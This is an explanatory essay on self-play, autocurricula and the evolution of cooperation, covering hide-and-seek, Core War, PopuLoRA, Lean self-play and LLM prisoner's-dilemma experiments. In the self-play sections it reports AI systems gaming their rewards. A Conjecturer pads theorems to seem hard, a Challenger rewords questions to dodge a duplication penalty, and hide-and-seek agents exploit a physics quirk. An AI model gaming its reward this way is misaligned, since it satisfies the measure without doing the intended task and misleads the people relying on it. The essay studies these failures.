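*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a one-player version of Go in which the player puts black stones on a 19 by 19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places white stones on the same board, produces a game that people have studied for thousands of years.

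Leibo and colleagues hypothesize that interacting agents sometimes produce a curriculum for each other, which they call an autocurriculum. When one agent finds a new strategy, the best reply to it changes, so the others have to learn something new, and their replies then change the problem for the first agent. The agents explore without being told to, because each does what currently works best, and that keeps changing. Leibo and colleagues think life on Earth got its supply of new problems this way. For instance, early photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, and later organisms evolved to depend on it.

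Self-play, which means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, also keeps the difficulty about right. The Elo rating system used in chess gives a simple model of why this helps. If two players have ratings $r_1$ and $r_2$ on a suitable scale, the first wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

A small gain in $r_1$ raises the win probability $P$ at the rate $P(1-P)$. This rate is 0.25 against an equal opponent, but only 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, against an opponent that the player already beats 99% of the time. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that training against a much weaker opponent therefore gives almost no signal. The same is true of a much stronger opponent.

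### From sorting networks to hide-and-seek

In an early demonstration in 1990, the computer scientist Danny Hillis set out to evolve sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. Each comparison looks at two positions and swaps their contents if they are out of order. For lists of 16 items, the best known network used 60 comparisons. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list, but there are $2^{16}$ = 65,536 lists of zeros and ones to test, and a mediocre network sorts most of them correctly.

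Hillis therefore evolved the tests as well. Networks scored points for sorting the test lists they met, and sets of test lists scored points when networks failed on them. As soon as most networks could handle a certain kind of list, lists of that kind stopped reproducing and harder ones took over. Without evolving tests, his best network needed 65 comparisons. With them it needed 61, one more than the record. (He had given every network the same 32 opening comparisons as the best human designs, so evolution only had to find the rest.)

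In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims evolved both the bodies and the brains of simulated creatures built from blocks. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and tried to get hold of it. If they finished at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the cube, the first one's fitness was

$$1 + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_1 + d_2}$$

A creature that ended one unit from the cube, with its opponent three units from it, scored 1.5 and the opponent 0.5. Because the score depended on both distances, keeping the opponent away was as good as getting close. Sims typically used populations of 300 and about 100 generations. Some creatures evolved to fall on the cube, others to wrap an arm around it, and others to shove the opponent aside first.

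OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is the best-known modern example, although it used reinforcement learning and not evolution. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated room with boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders earned 1 point at each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers had to wait for the first 40% of each game. No one got points for touching an object, yet the teams learned to use them:

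| Games played (millions, approximate) | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Seekers chase and hiders run |
| 25 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| 380 | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and "surf" it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

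Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents could surf on boxes because the simulation let them push themselves along even while standing on a box they were holding. Other agents ran out of the play area behind portable walls of boxes. The designers had chosen how to score the agents but had not foreseen these strategies.

The agents' skills were also narrower than they look in the pictures. When the team retrained the agents on five new tasks in the same simulator, hide-and-seek experience gave a slight advantage over other starting points on three. On building a shelter around an object, which seems like the ideal test, the experienced agents learned a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch. An autocurriculum ends when the world contains no more useful strategies, and Baker and colleagues think the game as it stands probably has no seventh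 stage.

In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) trained an attacker, which designs waves of enemy units, against four defenders. When the attacker and defenders both learned, the attacker struck from two sides at once in 94% of games, compared with 13.7% when it trained against defenders that acted at random. The defenders spread out to cover several threats in 92.6% of games after training against a learning attacker, compared with 13.2% after training against a random one. This is good evidence that opponents matter, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the opponent's learning, because a random opponent is also very bad at the game. Training against a skilled opponent that never changed might have produced the same tactics.

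### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) combined competition with a language model that writes the mutations. The title refers to the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name to describe species that must keep evolving because their rivals do.

The experiment used Core War, a game from 1984 in which small programs called warriors fight in a shared simulated computer memory, typically of 8,000 cells. The machine does not distinguish code from data, so warriors can overwrite each other's instructions and their own. A warrior dies when it has nothing left to run, usually because it has executed a fatal instruction written by an opponent. Some warriors scatter such instructions across the memory, some copy themselves, and some search for an opponent before attacking.

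In a battle of $N$ warriors, the program awards $N$ points at a constant rate, split equally among the warriors still alive. If one of two warriors dies a quarter of the way through, it gets 0.25 points and the survivor gets 1.75. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, received a short manual for the Core War language and a warrior to modify. Selection kept the best warrior of each behavioural type, defined by how many parallel processes it started and how much memory it touched. Keeping only the best warrior overall worked clearly worse.

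Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors against one fixed opponent at a time, using 294 human-written warriors as the opponents. A warrior that the language model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7% of the human-written warriors on average. After 1,000 evolutionary steps against each opponent, the evolved warriors collectively beat 89.1% of them, and beat or tied 96.3%. But the individual evolved warriors were specialists, and on average each beat or tied only 27.9% of the human-written ones.

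In the full method, each round evolves a new warrior that fights all the champions of earlier rounds together. The team ran this 96 times from different starting warriors and tested the champions in duels with 317 human warriors not used in training. The share that a champion could beat or tie rose from round to round. One of the better champions beat 80% and tied another 4%. Training against a small but growing set of opponents, nearly all produced by the program itself, therefore made the warriors better against unfamiliar opponents.

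The 96 runs also became more alike in behaviour, though not in source code. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its list of scores against the human warriors, and the differences between runs on this measure shrank over the rounds. They compare this with the repeated evolution of eyes in nature. The effect was weak, however, and showed up only in the statistics of many runs. On the fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Champions also changed less from one round to the next as a run went on, but this is partly a result of the method, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opponents. The tenth, for example, is only one of ten.

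When each new warrior faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest one, the number of cycles fell by 77%. A cycle is a set of three warriors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Some of the results were predictable without running the battles. A simple statistical model given only a numerical summary of a warrior's source code explained 46% of the variation in how many human-written warriors that warrior could handle. That is useful for screening but far from enough to predict what a given warrior will do. A surprise would have been harmless here, because the warriors run only on an artificial machine, in a language that real computers do not execute.

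### Teachers that evolve with their students

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) used competition to train the language models themselves. "Teachers" write small programming problems and "students" try to solve them. They all share one fixed 7-billion-parameter model, and each has its own small set of added parameters (a LoRA adapter). A program runs the code and checks the answers. The teacher's reward is the share of the student's attempts that fail, so a problem solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. The teacher gets nothing for a problem the student never solves, and loses a point for one that does not run.

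The main experiment had four teachers and four students. They learned mostly by reinforcement learning, but every ten steps the program deleted the worst teacher and the worst student and replaced them with mutated or recombined copies of better ones.

For comparison, the team trained a single model that wrote problems for itself. Its success rate rose to nearly 100% because it had learned to write problems it could solve. By step 100 it produced programs as trivial as multiplying a number by three. In the population, success rates rose and fell as teachers and students took turns in the lead, and the programs became longer and more complex. The average member of the population then did better on outside tests, solving 27.0% of a set of recent competitive-programming problems, against 17.3% for the single model, and averaging 38.2% on seven mathematics tests, against 34.1%. On two easier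 programming tests the gap was under two points.

Each member had as much training as the single model, so the population used about eight times as much, although sharing the fixed model kept the running time to 1.31 times that of the single model. Evolution probably didn't contribute very much. One teacher with one student already avoided the collapse and beat the single model on most tests, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues name the separation of the teacher and student roles as the main cause. They also say that new behaviour came from the reinforcement learning, while mutation and recombination reshuffled what the models had already learned.

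### When winning is not progress

The cycles in Core War are an example of intransitivity, as in rock-paper-scissors. Most games combine some intransitivity with ordinary differences in skill. Suppose three agents play for points, and the table gives the average margin by which the agent in each row wins or loses.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +7 | −1 | +2 |
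| B | −7 | 0 | +7 | 0 |
| C | +1 | −7 | 0 | −2 |

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and both have the same options, splits into a skill part and a cyclic part:

$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w) + c(v,w)$$

Here $\phi(v,w)$ is the margin of agent $v$ over agent $w$, $f$ is an agent's row average, and $c$ is the remainder, which sums to zero along every row. On skill alone, A should beat B by 2, B should beat C by 2, and A should beat C by 4. The remainder adds 5 points for A against B, for B against C, and for C against A. C's 5 points exceed A's 4-point advantage in skill, so C beats A by 1.

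If self-play starts with A in this table, it next selects C, the only agent that beats A, even though C is the worst of the three on average. It then selects B, which beats C, and then A, which beats B. Each new agent beats the one before it, but after three steps the search is back at A.

The scope for such cycles grows quickly with the number of agents. According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), the split into a skill part and a cyclic part is unique, and for $m$ agents the skill part has $m-1$ independent numbers while the cyclic part has $(m-1)(m-2)/2$. With 100 agents, that is 99 and 4,851. Real games need not be as cyclic as this allows. In 2020 Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues compared them to a spinning top, with skill as the upright axis and the width at each height showing how many strategies beat each other in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and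 narrow near the tip, so cycles should matter most for players of middling strength. *A-PSRO* (2023) uses the same comparison and notes that methods that only follow the gradient often get stuck cycling at one level of skill.

A game can have a cyclic part and still have a clear ranking without a cycle. If the leftover in the example were 3 points instead of 5, A would beat B by 5, B would beat C by 5 and A would beat C by 1, so A would rank first, B second and C third. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) even constructs rare games that have a clear ranking but only cyclic parts under a related decomposition.

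"Skill" in this sense also depends on which agents are playing. Adding a second copy of C to the table raises B's average to 1.75 and lowers A's to 1.25, so B becomes the best agent although no agent has changed. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) avoids this by rating agents against a Nash equilibrium, which here is a mixture of agents that no agent beats on average. In the example, the mixture contains A, B and C in the proportions 7 to 1 to 7. Extra copies of C split C's share between them and don't change the ratings. By this measure all three agents are equally good, which seems a fair description of a game in which each loses to one of the others.

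### Rock-paper-scissors in the replicator equation

The replicator equation, in which a type's share grows in proportion to its fitness advantage, makes the circling exact. Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the shares of rock, paper and scissors, and let a win add 1 to fitness and a loss subtract 1. Rock's fitness is then $s - p$. Average fitness is always zero, because every win is someone else's loss, so

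$$\dot r = r(s-p), \qquad \dot p = p(r-s), \qquad \dot s = s(p-r)$$

If we divide each equation by the type's own share and add the three together, the right-hand sides cancel, so the product $r\,p\,s$ never changes. That product is largest when the three types are equally common and zero when any of them is missing. A population that starts between these extremes can never reach the even mix or lose a type, so it must cycle.

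If a population playing rock-paper-scissors starts with 50% rock and 25% each of the others, paper spreads at the expense of scissors until it reaches 50%. Then scissors rises to 50%, followed by rock again. Close to the even mix, a full cycle takes about 11 generations. Average fitness stays at exactly zero, even though selection works at full strength the whole time. Average scores therefore don't reveal the cycling, and the continual success of one strategy or another doesn't mean the population is improving.

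With separate generations, the product of the shares falls a little each time, so the swings widen until one type dies out in any finite population. If scissors die out first, paper takes over, and it will lose to the first scissors mutant that appears. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) review how coevolution fails and note that random mutation can damp these swings or keep them going. They add that intransitivity can also help by stopping a single strategy from taking over too early.

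The equations also suggest a remedy, which is to make agents play against the population's whole history and not just its current members. Over a complete lap, rock's share returns to where it began, so its growth rate $s - p$ must average zero. Scissors and paper therefore have the same average share, and by the same argument all three average one third. The population never settles on the even mix, but its history averages to it, so an agent that plays against that history finds no bias to exploit.

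### Losing contact and forgetting

An arms race can also stop because one side gets too far ahead. Biologists and programmers have several names for this, and Shi and colleagues call it detachment. If a predator catches every prey animal, slightly faster prey do no better than slow ones, so selection stops acting on the prey and their traits drift at random. The predators gain nothing from further improvement either. Detachment tends to happen when one population evolves faster than the other. To avoid this, PopuLoRA mostly pairs teachers with students of similar strength.

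Forgetting is a different problem, because it can happen even in a game with a clear order of skill. Suppose every agent has learned to punish a certain bad opening. Once opponents stop playing it, the agents no longer practise punishing it and lose the skill, so the opening starts to win again. Leibo and colleagues warn that a newer generation may then lose to an older one, and the curriculum may return to earlier challenges.

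Some forgetting is harmless. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play, rediscovered standard sequences of moves that human experts use and later dropped some of them for new variations, presumably because the new ones were better. Self-play has generally worked well in Go and chess. Both games have a huge space of strategies, and in practice a program that gets better at beating itself usually gets better at the game.

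### Archives and leagues

The obvious remedy for both cycling and forgetting is to keep old opponents and go on playing them, as Digital Red Queen does. But testing every agent against every other takes 4,950 pairings for 100 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. Each new opponent also counts for less as the archive grows, so the curriculum changes more slowly.

AlphaStar, which DeepMind built in 2019 to play the strategy game StarCraft II, used a more elaborate archive called a league. StarCraft has many strategies that counter each other, and players cannot see most of what their opponents do. AlphaStar's main agents played against themselves and against frozen copies of past agents, more often against those that still beat them. For example, if the program weights each opponent by the square of its chance of winning, an opponent that wins half its games against the agent is chosen 25 times as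 often as one that wins a tenth. The league also contained "exploiters", which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole and did not have to be good players otherwise. After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Its agents learned by reinforcement learning and began by imitating human games, so its success is evidence for leagues more than for evolution from scratch.

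Balduzzi and colleagues argue that training agents against the opponents they lose to can make a population less varied. For example, rock that trains against paper becomes more like scissors, paper becomes more like rock, and all three strategies become more alike. Their method instead trains each agent against the ones it already beats or ties. They tested it on Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area, and on a similar game with continuous choices. It did better than two other population methods, and plain self-play did worst.

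However, that comparison used only the last agent from self-play. When the team kept all the agents self-play had produced, the collection did slightly better than the two other population methods in Blotto, though still worse than the new one. In the other game, it still came last. So some of the benefit of these methods comes from keeping earlier agents.

Shi and colleagues try a method that needs less computation, in which each candidate has to do well against both the current opponents and a single reference opponent. The reference changes only when the population has clearly surpassed it. On ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a plain evolution strategy drifted slightly further from playing the three moves equally often. With the reference, it ended more than 150 times closer by a standard measure of distance. A method that uses gradients came much closer still. With 1,000 possible moves,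 a method that keeps a growing archive of strategies did about ten times better than the single reference. The reference improves results with little extra computation when gradients aren't available, but it does not replace an archive in large games.

### Why self-play with language models levels off

In chess, the rules decide who has won, and the goal is to beat strong opponents. When one language model writes problems for another to solve, its score usually depends on how often the solver succeeds. This score measures how hard the problems are for the solver, so the model writing them can score well even if the solver learns nothing useful from them.

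In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied self-play to mathematics. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and a fixed set of 3,323 problems. One copy of the model, the Conjecturer, wrote new practice problems, and another, the Solver, tried to prove them. The Conjecturer received a higher reward for harder problems, as long as the Solver proved them at least once.

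Over a long training run, the Conjecturer learned to make problems hard by giving them messy conclusions. More than 80% of its theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The Solver could prove many of these theorems, so training was going well by the usual measure, but the extra practice did not help it with the original problems.

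The remedy has two parts. First, the Conjecturer has to base each practice problem on a specific problem that the Solver has not yet solved. Second, a third copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and cleanly stated the new problem is, and the program multiplies this score by the reward for difficulty. After 6.3 million attempted proofs, the small model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family solves in four tries each. This comparison gives a sense of scale, but it is not an even one, because the larger model had no such practice on these problems.

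By fitting a curve to each run, Bailey and colleagues estimated that the full method levels off at solving 67.1% of the problems, about 7% higher than reinforcement learning without invented problems. Without the Guide, which acts as a judge, the estimate is 65.5%. The team treats differences below 1.1% with caution, so the Guide's contribution is probably real but small. Removing both the Guide and the link to unsolved problems eliminated the whole benefit of self-play, so the link seems to matter more than the Guide.

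Training with a Conjecturer that never learned worked better than training without one, but the Solver soon mastered every problem that Conjecturer could produce. The Solver can also cause a stall. Under one common training method, its answers became almost identical from one attempt to the next, so it solved each problem either every time or never. The Conjecturer earns no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, which is another example of detachment.

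Bailey and colleagues estimate that their version of self-play would stop with about a third of the problems unsolved, although they say nothing in principle limits what self-play can learn. They expect that the hardest problems would need a Guide that also learns. The Guide in their experiment used a fixed rubric, which the team wrote by reading the Conjecturer's output during a long trial run and noting flaws.

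A model that writes problems can also repeat itself in ways that are easy to miss. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied R-Zero, a method in which a Challenger writes questions and gets the highest reward when about half of the Solver's answers agree. R-Zero penalises questions that share too many words with others in the same batch. The Challenger got better at avoiding this penalty by rewording questions and reusing ideas from earlier batches. For example, a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits can come back as one about the wheels of different vehicles that uses the same equations. The share of questions that another language model judged to be duplicates of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%.

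The Solver, a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged 42.6% on seven mathematics tests before training, 49.1% after three rounds of R-Zero, and 42.9% after five. Li and colleagues gave the Challenger's reward a memory of all past questions. They also had a model translate each question into a short program, so that the penalty compares solution methods instead of wording. With both changes, the average kept rising for five rounds, to 52.6%. The memory contributed about three points and the translation about two.

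Even then, 53% of the new questions in the last round duplicated old ones, and the experiment ran for only five rounds, compared with 200 for Bailey and colleagues. A larger model improved on average, but its score on one competition test, the 2025 AIME, fell from 16.7% to 12.2%. The translation into code also works only for questions that a short program can answer. Like the Guide's scoring rules, the translation is a fixed measure of quality that people chose, so a Challenger with enough training might learn to satisfy it without writing better questions.

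## How selection can favour cooperation

Evolution has produced a lot of cooperation as well as competition. Genes share chromosomes, cells build bodies together, and people help strangers they will never see again. In the simplest model of selection, cooperation does not evolve, because individuals who accept help without giving any leave more offspring than those who give it. Biologists have identified several conditions that reverse this result, and each has a rough counterpart among artificial agents.

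### Why helpers lose

Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes a cooperator's help by its cost $c$ to the helper and its benefit $b$ to the recipient, both measured in fitness. Suppose a share $x$ of a large population cooperates, the rest defect, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The two types then have fitness

$$f_C = bx - c, \qquad f_D = bx$$

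Cooperators and defectors receive the same amount of help, so their fitness differs only by the cost of cooperating, and defectors take over however large the benefit is. Average fitness is $(b-c)x$, so it falls as cooperators disappear. Selection therefore makes the whole population worse off, whereas in rock-paper-scissors it left average fitness unchanged.

Cooperation can spread only if cooperators receive more help than defectors do. If a cooperator receives help with probability $p_C$ and a defector with probability $p_D$, cooperators do better when

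$$b\,(p_C - p_D) > c$$

Nowak describes five mechanisms that can open such a gap.

### Five routes to cooperation

The table gives Nowak's condition for each route, what it requires when the benefit is three times the cost, and a counterpart among artificial agents.

| Route | Condition | If $b = 3c$ | Artificial counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | $r > c/b$ | Relatedness above 1/3 | Copies or close variants of one program |
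| Direct reciprocity | $w > c/b$ | Chance of meeting again above 1/3 | Agents that deal with each other repeatedly and keep records |
| Indirect reciprocity | $q > c/b$ | Chance of knowing a reputation above 1/3 | Public ratings tied to a lasting identity |
| Networks | $b/c > k$ | Fewer than 3 neighbours on average | Agents that exchange work with a few fixed partners |
| Group selection | $b/c > 1 + n/m$ | Maximum group size less than twice the number of groups | Teams that grow, split or disappear according to their results |

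Kin selection works because relatives tend to carry the same genes. Suppose a partner shares the helper's version of a gene by descent with probability $r$, and is otherwise a random member of the population. A cooperator's chance of receiving help is then higher than a defector's by $r$, so selection favours cooperation when $rb > c$, which is Hamilton's rule. Brothers have an $r$ of 1/2 and cousins 1/8, so the benefit $b$ must be more than twice the cost $c$ for brothers and more than eight times the cost for cousins. Exact copies of a program have an $r$ of 1, so selection favours helping a copy whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. But the copies must share the trait under selection. If selection acts on prompts, two agents with the same underlying model and unrelated prompts may have an $r$ of zero.

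Direct reciprocity needs repeated meetings. The standard strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. If the chance of another round is always $w$, a pair meets for $1/(1-w)$ rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each gain $b-c$ per round, while a defector playing against tit-for-tat gains $b$ in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat resists defectors if $(b-c)/(1-w) > b$, which simplifies to $w > c/b$. An agent deleted after one task has $w = 0$, unless its successor inherits its records.

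With indirect reciprocity, the reward for helping comes from third parties. In a population that helps everyone except known defectors, a defector still gets help when its partner doesn't know its record, which happens with probability $1-q$. It therefore earns $b(1-q)$ on average, while a cooperator earns $b-c$, so cooperation holds if $q > c/b$. An artificial agent lowers $q$ if it can discard a bad record by opening a new account. Tracking reputations takes memory and communication, and Nowak presumes that selection for this played a decisive role in the evolution of human intelligence. Other researchers have tested this idea by evolving small neural networks.

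In a network, cooperators can survive without memory or reputations by forming clusters in which they mostly help each other. On a square grid where everyone has four neighbours, the benefit must be more than four times the cost. (This rule assumes that neighbours compete to fill a place after its occupant dies. Under some other replacement rules the network doesn't help cooperators at all, so a programmer's choice of rule can decide the outcome.)

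Nowak's model of group selection divides a population into $m$ groups of at most $n$ members. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators within any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often, and each split removes another group. With 10 groups of up to 10 members, selection favours cooperation only if the benefit exceeds twice the cost. With 10 groups of up to 50, the benefit must exceed six times the cost, because large groups give defectors more room to spread. These thresholds hold when selection is weak and groups rarely split.

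Nowak leaves punishment off the list. He accepts that it can raise the level of cooperation, but in the models he reviews it works only alongside reputation, networks or group selection. Punishing also reduces the punisher's own fitness, so it needs explaining just as cooperation does.

### Tit-for-tat against constant defection

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual test of direct reciprocity. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

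The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs that would play the game repeatedly against each other. Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry and won, as he recalls on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*. It won again in a larger tournament with 62 entries from experts and hobbyists. These wins show that tit-for-tat does well against many strategies that people think of, but a tournament ranks programs only against the other entries. Whether tit-for-tat would spread in an evolving population depends on which other strategies are present.

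Suppose it shares a population with players who always defect, and each match lasts ten rounds. The total scores are:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defection | 14 | 10 |

If a share $p$ of the population plays tit-for-tat and players meet at random, tit-for-tat does better on average when

$$30p + 9(1-p) > 14p + 10(1-p)$$

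which simplifies to $p > 1/17$, or about 6%. Against a defector, tit-for-tat loses one point in the first round compared with what another defector would get. Against its own kind it gains 16 points, so it needs few partners to come out ahead. Below 1/17 it dies out, and above 1/17 it takes over. With $n$ rounds, the threshold is $1/(2n-3)$, so matches of 100 rounds lower it to 1 in 197, and with two rounds tit-for-tat can never spread.

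Axelrod argued that tit-for-tat could reach 6% of a population of defectors by starting in a small cluster. If a rare tit-for-tat player meets others of its kind in 5% of its matches, perhaps because relatives live nearby, it averages 10.05 points, while the defectors around it get 10.

Tit-for-tat never beats its opponent in a match. It ties with itself and loses 9 to 14 to a defector, but it spreads because its matches produce more points in total. If the fitness function counted the margin of victory, as in Karl Sims's contests over a cube, constant defection would win. Programmers who reward only relative success therefore rule out this kind of cooperation.

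Cooperation is also vulnerable when the number of rounds is fixed, because nobody can retaliate after the last one. A mutant that cooperates nine times and then defects scores 32 against tit-for-tat. Once that mutant is common, one that defects from the ninth round does better still, and cooperation can disappear round by round, starting from the last. An uncertain ending, as in Nowak's model, avoids this.

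### Mistakes and excessive kindness

Tit-for-tat can't correct errors. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another accident can restore cooperation or leave both defecting. In a long enough game, even very rare errors bring the average down to 2.25, which is what two players would get by choosing each move by tossing a coin.

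Generous tit-for-tat sometimes forgives a defection, with probability $1 - c/b$ in Nowak's version. Another remedy, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats a move that did well and changes one that did badly. If one of two players using this strategy defects by accident, it defects again because it earned 5, and the other switches to defection because it earned 0. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. But a constant defector averages 3 points a round against win-stay, lose-shift, which averages only 0.5. Nowak therefore describes tit-for-tat as good at starting cooperation among defectors, and win-stay, lose-shift as better at maintaining it.

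*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin, 2026) simulated populations of 100 players in which 2% of moves went wrong. Players cooperated about 81% of the time. Strategies that remember two rounds, such as one that retaliates only after two defections in a row, made up 61% of the population. Cooperation survived error rates of up to about 15% and collapsed above that. Three of the two-round strategies took over every time they were introduced into a population of players who always defect. That was ten times the rate expected by chance, which implies that they started as about a tenth of the population, so the result doesn't explain how a single mutant could spread.

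Cooperation can also decay when everyone cooperates. In a population of tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes, unconditional cooperators score 30 like everyone else, so selection doesn't remove them and their numbers drift. A defector scores 50 against an unconditional cooperator and 14 against tit-for-tat. Once unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9 of the population, defectors average more than 30 and can invade. Mistakes increase this risk, because unconditional cooperators avoid the feuds and outscore tit-for-tat.

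Reputation systems have the same problem. Players who help everyone don't have to make the effort of refusing defectors, and if such players become common, defectors can return. Theorists have found eight rules for assigning reputations that avoid this when reputations are either good or bad. All eight require players to refuse help to anyone with a bad reputation, and let those who refuse keep their own good reputation.

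### When cooperators become one individual

Cooperation sometimes went so far that the cooperators stopped being separate individuals. In these major transitions, units that once reproduced alone came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) lists the usual examples: self-replicating molecules joined into chromosomes and simple cells, simple cells combined into complex ones, complex cells formed multicellular bodies, and some animals formed colonies in which most members do not breed.

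A larger whole can hold together only if its parts gain little by competing with each other. Watson and colleagues mention several arrangements that prevent such cheating:

- **A single-cell start.** An animal usually grows from one fertilised egg, so its cells begin as near-identical copies, with a relatedness close to 1.
- **A separate germ line.** Only eggs and sperm can have descendants in the next generation. A liver cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves nothing behind when the body dies.
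- **Linked genes.** A cell copies all the genes on a chromosome together, so no gene can race ahead of the others.
- **Compartments.** Molecules enclosed in the same cell depend on its survival, so a cell full of freeloaders tends to take them down with it.
- **Inheritance from parent to offspring.** Mitochondria, the former bacteria that supply animal cells with energy, normally reach a new host only through its mother's egg. They do well only if their host has offspring.

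Each arrangement reduces differences in reproduction between the parts. If all the parts of a body have the same fitness, the covariance in the Price equation is zero within the body, and selection can act only on differences between bodies. No arrangement removes the differences within a body completely, and cancer is one result.

A programmer can impose a transition by copying and deleting a team of agents as one unit. It is an open question whether selection tends to produce such units by itself. Selection cannot favour traits that would make a larger individual work well until that individual exists. Watson and colleagues look for an answer in neural networks, where small adjustments to the connections between simple parts can organise the whole. They argue that selection can adjust relationships between organisms in an equivalent way. Some researchers have asked whether humans and AI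 systems could go through a transition together.

### Did language models evolve cooperation?

Language models complicate experiments on the evolution of cooperation because they may cooperate before any selection takes place. Their training data includes discussions of tit-for-tat, reputation and human morality, and developers have trained them to be helpful.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested indirect reciprocity with models that are now long out of date. Twelve agents started with 10 units each. In every round, each donor gave away some share of its holdings and the recipient got twice that amount. No pair met twice, but donors could see what the recipient had last given and to whom, what that agent had given before that, and so on, up to three rounds back. After 12 rounds, the program kept the richest six agents. Six new agents then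 read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process ran for ten generations.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all five of its runs. Between the first and tenth generations, the opening donation in a typical strategy fell from 20% to 6% for GPT-4o and rose from 40% to 62% for Claude. Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50 to 54% on average, compared with 44 and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold of initial cooperation, as with tit-for-tat, though five runs are weak evidence for one.

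The increase may not have come from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may have been biased towards changing strategies in a particular direction when it rewrote them, an effect that belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out this bias. There was also some sign of selection, which favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run but only two of the best GPT-4o run.

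A control without selection would help to separate the two effects. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports such a control in an experiment where a language model rewrote the prompts of agents that do arithmetic. When the program removed agents at random, average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds. With ten runs, this rise could have been chance, but a bias of that size could easily be mistaken for selection in an experiment without a control.

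Zúñiga Bolívar (May 2026) compared four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using three styles of prompt. For each of the 12 combinations, the model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into code. Twelve agents, four with each attitude, then played strategies drawn at random from the set for their attitude. The program repeatedly copied one agent, favouring those with high scores, and deleted another at random, until only one attitude was left.

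Across 500 runs per combination, cooperation won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the neutral attitude came narrowly first in the other two. Aggression won between 2% and 27% of the time, below the 33% expected by chance. Aggression's losses are more informative than cooperation's wins, because neutral and cooperative strategies were often nearly the same. With the simplest prompt, these two kinds of strategy cooperated with each other at least 94% of the time in all four models.

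Selection did favour cooperation here. With the simplest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies scored more than its aggressive ones against all three attitudes. But selection could choose only among strategies the model had written before the run. The result also depended on how good the aggressive strategies were. When the same model criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones' scores rose from 61% to 91% of the cooperative ones', and aggression won 23% of runs instead of 2%.

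Noise also weakened cooperation. When 10% of moves went wrong, aggression won more often in all 12 combinations. When eight of the 12 agents also started out aggressive, aggression won 52 to 77% of runs. Chance alone would give 67%, so in most cases selection still slightly opposed aggression, but not enough to stop it from winning more than half the runs.

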